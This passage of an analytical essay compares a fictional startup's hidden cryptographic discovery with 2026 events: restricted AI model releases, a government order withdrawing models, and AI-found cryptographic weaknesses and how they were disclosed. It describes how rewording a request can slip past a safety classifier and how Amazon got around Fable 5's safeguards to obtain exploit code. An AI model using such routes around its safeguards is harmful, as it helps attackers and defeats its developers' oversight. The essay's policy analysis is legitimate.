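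The decision meant giving up sales to the general public. Anthropic also promised its partners up to $100 million in free usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less cash than their face value, because they covered its own service at its own prices. The partners, which included several of the world's largest technology companies, would pay once the credits ran out.

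Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to give it to only a small group of companies. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many others would have equally capable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

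The charge of publicity-seeking also came back. Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Amodei and Clark co-wrote OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement. In Marcus's view, they have been repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

The evidence of danger is much better this time. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model did significantly better than earlier ones on simulated attacks with many steps. By June the partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in July Anthropic announced that the model had also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic could still have had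 a commercial motive, because even a true warning about a powerful product advertises it.

Marcus's third step, release, did follow quickly. On 2 June Anthropic let about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries join, including power, water and healthcare companies. It wrote then that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop", as had every other developer as far as it knew. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough less than three months earlier; the gap was exactly nine weeks.

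Anthropic says it kept back the dangerous function and released the rest. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version, share an underlying model. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests that could help with hacking. When they block one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The company set these classifiers so strictly that they also block many harmless requests. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and almost all harmful requests score above 60. If the company blocked everything above 60, an attacker could get through by rewording a request to lower its score by five points. Blocking everything above 30 would stop that trick, but the model would also refuse to help many ordinary programmers.

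Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on this problem in the month before the launch. Government and private testers had also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a way to disable them broadly. These efforts make the release easier to defend, but they don't fully explain how safeguards that didn't exist on 2 June were ready a week later. Either the earlier post was out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company accepted a lower standard than the post implied.

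### The government withdraws two models

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter didn't specify the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

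*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. For example, an engineer in Seattle who shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague is legally exporting it to Canada. The department can also immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

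It was unclear whether export controls covered foreigners' use of Fable 5, because users send it questions over the internet and the model's weights never leave the servers. Rozenshtein notes that the controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them. An order limited to the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

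The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of its report. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

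Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reports that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including weaker Anthropic models and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep the ability from attackers.

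Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's motives were also open to question. The Pentagon had already cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

The dispute ended within three weeks. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July.

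By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models that could affect national security, and to tell them promptly about serious ways around its safeguards. It also began drafting, with other companies, a scale for judging such methods by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily someone could find them.

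Under the April restriction, defenders got the new model first, but under the June order they lost access to the newest version too. Anthropic removed Fable 5 within hours, although it was available to hundreds of millions of people, roughly the audience PiperNet was about to reach. The company could do this because the model ran on servers. Nobody could have withdrawn published weights like those of GPT-2, or a decentralized network, in the same way.

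The government then restricted other releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. By October the government still hadn't published its framework for new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

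That June, Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. But he wanted it to act on an independent assessment, with protections against political favoritism. Pied Piper's founders might have welcomed such a power, because an official order would have stopped the launch without any sabotage. Every competitor would also have learned from the order that the government thought PiperNet was dangerous.

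Anthropic still divides its models this way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only approved security teams and biologists can use, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

### What the announcements gave away

None of these companies is known to have faked a failure, and several publicly announced what they were holding back. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 said they had built something powerful enough to be dangerous and explained why they wouldn't release it to the public. In doing so, they told competitors that the capability was possible, which is the fact Pied Piper's founders try hardest to hide. Schmidt did the same for face recognition in 2011. Facebook's hat and the first Claude stayed out of the news at the time, but neither Facebook nor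 Anthropic had to invent a story to explain them.

A faked failure that worked would look like any other bad product, so there could be examples that nobody has recognized. Large companies would find it difficult, though, because far more than five people would know and a deliberate public flop would expose the company to shareholder lawsuits. A company that hasn't shown the product to anyone can usually get the same secrecy by keeping quiet.

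Announcing a capability also has benefits that the founders gave up. Anthropic could not have asked dozens of organizations to fix their software without telling them why it was urgent. The announcement also brought Anthropic customers and influence, so its restraint partly served its commercial interests, which the founders' plan could not have done.

The announcements probably did less to help competitors than the founders would have feared, because many of those competitors were already close.

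| Product held back | Working inside the company | Outsiders with something similar | Company's own general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | By February 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 |
| Google's tool for identifying strangers | By 2011 | Clearview AI, by 2019 | None |
| The first Claude | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | OpenAI, finishing a similar model in April 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 with safeguards |

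In the three cases involving language models, the company's lead was under a year, compared with an average of about seven years for the cryptographic secrets of the 1970s. Only GPT-2's imitators clearly benefited from an announcement. OpenAI built ChatGPT before Claude was public, and it was already finishing its own hacking model when Anthropic announced Mythos. AI companies use similar methods and buy similar computers, so when one succeeds, the others are often only months behind.

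If rivals were close to Pied Piper's discovery, neither a faked failure nor a quiet cancellation would have protected it for long. If someone rediscovered the method every six months on average, the founders would have only about a 14 percent chance of keeping it to themselves for a year. They kept it secret for ten years, which makes sense only if Son of Anton had found something much harder to reproduce than a better language model.

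Competition also affected how long the companies waited. Anthropic released Claude after ChatGPT had removed most of the reason for holding it back, and OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after two graduates had published their own version. Google could hold back its face recognition tool for much longer because it earned its money elsewhere and faced large legal penalties if it launched the tool. Pied Piper had no other business, and Dinesh was right to expect that he would change his mind if he kept his password.

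## Cryptographic weaknesses found with AI in 2026, and who was told

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used AI to find weaknesses in real cryptography. These ranged from a flaw in a signature scheme that nobody had deployed to weaknesses in systems that protect the internet today. None of the companies is known to have hidden a finding, as Pied Piper's founders did, but they told different people at different times. In the most serious case, the public still doesn't know which systems are weak.

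### HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing documents and software, designed to withstand quantum computers. An international team developed it, including researchers at Leiden University and CWI, a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST was considering HAWK as a standard. Cryptographers had been able to look for flaws in it since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review.

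HAWK uses a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. On squared paper, you can reach every corner by combining steps of one square right, (1, 0), and one square up, (0, 1). Steps of (4, 3) and (5, 4) reach the same corners. Someone who knows only these long steps can work out the short ones: (5, 4) minus (4, 3) is (1, 1), and (4, 3) minus three of those is (1, 0). This is quick in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds. Roughly, a lattice scheme's public key describes the grid with long steps, and its secret key describes the same grid with short ones.

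Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a better attack on HAWK. The model identified a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

The attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but Anthropic thought this would remove much of HAWK's appeal, according to CyberScoop. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's demonstration code has an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, a figure that applies only to the smallest version of HAWK.

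Son of Anton's method in "Exit Event" is far more powerful than the attack on HAWK, which still requires work that grows exponentially with the length of the key. The attack also relies on a symmetry specific to HAWK and doesn't weaken other lattice schemes.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, roughly a month before it told the public, and agreed with them on when to announce it. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication. The newsletter qtonicquantum notes that the 17-hour figure can mislead, because the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. Nobody depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could safely publish everything and no user had to install a fix. NIST avoided standardizing a scheme that was weaker than it looked.

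On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard shared-key cipher. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. The attack works on seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on that version. Cryptographers study shortened ciphers to measure the full cipher's safety margin, which is still three rounds for AES with this key size.

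Cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is already replacing its public-key cryptography, so weaknesses that AI finds now can influence the choice of replacements. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines every hard problem public-key cryptography could use. In that case, people would still have shared-key ciphers but no safe way to exchange keys with strangers online.

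### Old RSA keys

Google DeepMind's findings affect 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were once common and are still used in some old equipment. NIST stopped allowing US government agencies to sign with them after 2013.

On 9 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures and to factor 1024-bit RSA keys. The forgery method gets around older protections on signatures, and the factoring method applies when an attacker wants to break many keys.

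Both attacks require substantial resources. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* ("Four billion queries for one forgery"), reports that the research reduced the computation required by a factor of 3.5. If each query is a request to the device that holds the key, and the device answers 1,000 requests a second, a single forgery would take about 46 days.

The usual remedy is a longer key. By the standard formula for the fastest known factoring method, a 2,048-bit key takes roughly a billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit one. Cutting that work by a factor of 3.5 makes no practical difference to someone using the longer key. DeepMind could announce its results openly because the people at risk had been able to protect themselves for years. Owners of equipment that can't use longer keys will have to replace it.

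AI had already helped people break shorter keys without finding any new weakness. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old public challenge. Claude coordinated the computing and didn't invent a new algorithm. Keys of 2,048 bits remain out of reach for ordinary computers, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, so those keys were already a poor choice before DeepMind's announcement.

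On 25 November, Google published six mathematics papers by an AI system called Cogentic, including one on factoring and one on discrete logarithms. According to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026), people wrote only the initial prompts. Mathematicians grade factoring methods on a scale from 0, for polynomial time, to 1, for exponential time. The best method with a full proof had been at 1/2 since 1992, and Cogentic proved that a method at 1/3 exists.

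Attackers already use a method that works at 1/3 in practice, so the papers are a smaller step toward breaking RSA than they may seem. A method like Son of Anton's would be at 0. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, said that Google had only removed the unproven assumptions behind the existing method. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes Guillemet and identifies the papers as a likely source of that week's rumors about RSA.

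### The lattice papers

Anthropic's four papers of 30 November deal with the systems that are replacing RSA and elliptic curves. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a shared key and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattices. An unreleased Claude model found a new quantum attack on the type of lattice both use, and a computer checked the proofs.

That type is called a structured lattice. Describing an ordinary lattice in 256 dimensions takes a table of 256 × 256 numbers, or 65,536. In a structured lattice, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the one before, apart from some changes of sign, so the first row of 256 numbers is enough. This makes keys much smaller and faster to use, but an attacker can try to exploit the pattern.

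Anthropic shared its results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, and informed the US government before publishing. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the papers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

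The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. A simple example is n^(log n) steps, using logarithms to base 2. If n is 256, its logarithm is 8, so the attack takes 256^8, or 2^64, steps. Doubling n to 512 raises the logarithm to 9 and the total to 512^9, or 2^81. A method that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

This formula leaves out the multiplier in the exponent, which can be enormous. If the exponent were 20 times larger, the attack would take 256^160 steps when n is 256, or 2^1280. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need far less work than the new one, and even they need far more than anyone can carry out.

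The attack would overtake older ones if designers made lattices stronger by increasing n, the length of each repeating row. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and use more blocks of that size. The smallest version of ML-KEM has two blocks in each row of its table and the largest has four. Adding blocks makes the new attack much slower, because the exponent in its running time grows with the number of blocks.

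Attackers would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Anthropic found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. Ryan (2026) wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

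Even so, the papers justify some caution. Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. Nobody knows whether an improvement would threaten keys of the sizes in use. The other three papers are more reassuring, because they strengthen the case for lattices without a repeating pattern. Schemes built on these lattices are slower and need bigger keys, but they give attackers less structure to exploit.

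CIRG therefore advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the strongest version they can run. Delaying would leave them with RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. CIRG also asked NIST to standardize systems based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

### A secret that partly leaked

The lattice papers followed a week of rumors about something worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more codebreaking "bombshells". Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Aaronson cited several reliable sources. Elon Musk helped spread the story, which grew into a claim that AI had broken RSA.

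Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, added to the speculation by sharing a link to a CIRG statement that wasn't public yet. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab Gain Traction* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's information security agency said on 30 November that it was examining claims about 2,048-bit RSA. Anthropic's papers appeared later that day and contained no such claim. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* (Otto, 2026) describes their findings as a slight weakening of the mathematics behind two standards.

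Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies warned about cryptography in current use. They said that the discoveries AI companies had reported to them did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems at once. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI companies* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

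On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was unrelated to the lattice papers. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which once hid its own invention of public-key cryptography. Whitehouse told journalists that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. According to Martin, when Whitehouse was asked who had made the discovery, he referred the question to the NSA.

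On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. The statement doesn't make clear how much the models did by themselves, or whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical ones that "have always existed". Replacing a faulty program can fix an ordinary software bug, but it wouldn't remove a weakness of that kind. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to make public. They have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and declined to reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

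It is unclear how serious the weaknesses are. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) thinks the joint statement suggests that the companies are not close to completely breaking any modern system. But neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries break an algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

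Whitehouse said he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and that exploiting it would remain "the domain of national security". This would fit an attack that works but is very expensive, like the rumored method that might need $100 million worth of energy to break one elliptic-curve key. It would also fit an attack that is still impractical for everyone. Valsorda's inference that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected remains unconfirmed.

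Officials had good reason to withhold the details, because the affected systems are still in use, but their vagueness caused confusion. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the evidence, since the NSA had said only that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with fears about banks and large parts of the internet. A short statement on the first day, naming the companies and ruling out an immediate break, might have prevented some of the confusion without helping an attacker.

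| Weakness | In use in 2026? | Who learned of it first | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | HAWK's designers, in June | The full attack, in July |
| 1,024-bit RSA | In some old equipment | DeepMind and the cryptographers working with it | Two cheaper attacks, in November |
| Structured lattices | Yes, increasingly | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The full papers, in November |
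| Unnamed algorithms | Yes | The US government, then Britain's | That weaknesses exist, in December |

The companies were more open about weaknesses that could do little harm if published. HAWK had no users, the lattice attack needs a machine that doesn't exist, and owners of short RSA keys had an established alternative. The companies withheld details only about weak systems that many people still depend on.

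### The move to new cryptography

The unnamed weaknesses made it more urgent to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which governments had already asked organizations to do because of the threat from quantum computers. Physics World reported that results from Google and the start-up Oratomic in 2026 suggested this threat could arrive sooner than many scientists had expected. According to the joint statement, the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses that the two AI companies found.

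| Who set the date | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Recommended date for moving to the new standards | 2029 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Remaining government systems | 2035 |
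| NCSC | The highest-priority systems in Britain | End of 2030 |

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing their cryptography several years earlier than they had planned. Making this change quickly is expensive for a large company, so the new schedules are some evidence that they take the discoveries seriously. The NCSC kept its dates. Whitehouse said that organizations had treated the dates as more flexible than intended, and that the dates "aren't optional".

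The American order puts key exchange ahead of signatures because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file in December 2026 that must stay private for 20 years. If someone records the message and breaks the encryption in 2035, the file will be exposed for the last 11 of those years, even if the hospital changes its systems in 2027. A forged signature, however, is useful only if somebody still trusts the old key when the attacker forges it.

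Matishak and Martin report that where operators can't install the new standards yet, the NSA suggests using longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA keys, with older systems. Other equipment has its cryptography built in for its whole working life, so a government that buys it today without post-quantum protection may have to throw it away early.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, in which two computers combine keys from different systems so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve would protect messages if the unnamed weaknesses were in the curve. It would help less against a future quantum computer that could run an improved lattice attack, because the same machine could break the curve with Shor's algorithm. Protecting messages from such a machine requires combining ML-KEM with a second post-quantum system that doesn't use lattices.

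Security agencies now also tell organizations to prepare for further surprises. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* urges them to make algorithms easy to replace, because cryptography is changing faster than organizations are used to. For example, a company could have all its programs call one central service for encryption. If an algorithm fails, engineers can replace it there without searching through thousands of programs.

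### How these cases compare with PiperNet

The AI companies looked for weaknesses deliberately, before releasing their models, and could study a result for weeks or months while keeping the model from the public. PiperNet's founders found a weakness as a side effect of making their network more efficient, and had only a few days to study it.

The real discoveries are also narrower than the fictional one. As far as anyone has disclosed, no AI has found a general polynomial-time method for discrete logarithms or factoring that runs on ordinary computers. But the unnamed weaknesses put Anthropic and OpenAI in much the same position as the founders, holding a mathematical secret about systems that people use every day. The companies gave the private warning that nobody in "Exit Event" seriously considers. They also had an advantage over the founders, because by 2026 people had finished standards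 to adopt.

These events partly support the founders' fear of leaks. Before any results were public, Aaronson had apparently heard that the companies had important ones, though it isn't clear whether his sources meant the lattice papers or the unnamed weaknesses. The NSA then confirmed that weaknesses existed and published a list of algorithms to remove. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard, because other researchers now know that a search could succeed and have some idea where to look. No method has leaked publicly, though, and outsiders don't know how much the rumors have sped up other people's work.

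The chance that others will independently find the same weakness is a better reason to warn people. If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same one, the other would still have known about it if either had stayed silent. Even if they found different ones, both did so in "recent months" with similar tools. They point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

If other groups found one of the unnamed weaknesses once every six months on average, the chance that at least one would do so by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems, would be about 69 percent. By the end of 2030, it would be over 99.9 percent. If the average were once every ten years, the figures would be about 6 and 34 percent. At the faster rate, organizations that wait for the official deadlines would almost certainly be too late, unless the attack remained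 too expensive to use.

Anthropic and OpenAI also used the joint statement to argue against limits on their research. They cited the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the fact that both found weaknesses supports it. Both are still adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

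Those safeguards could also hinder independent cryptographers. CIRG had asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Such a record would help people choose replacements, since a system that survived a month of attacks by a strong model deserves more trust than one nobody tested. The companies could publish failed attempts on the new standards without revealing anything about the weaknesses in the old ones.

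The founders would have had another reason to hesitate, because a private warning gives the secret to governments that also break codes. The NSA once helped IBM strengthen DES without explaining why. This time it has at least told the public to replace vulnerable systems, but until users do, the NSA knows about weaknesses that most of them can't identify. Whitehouse says that only national security agencies, a group that includes his own, could exploit these weaknesses.
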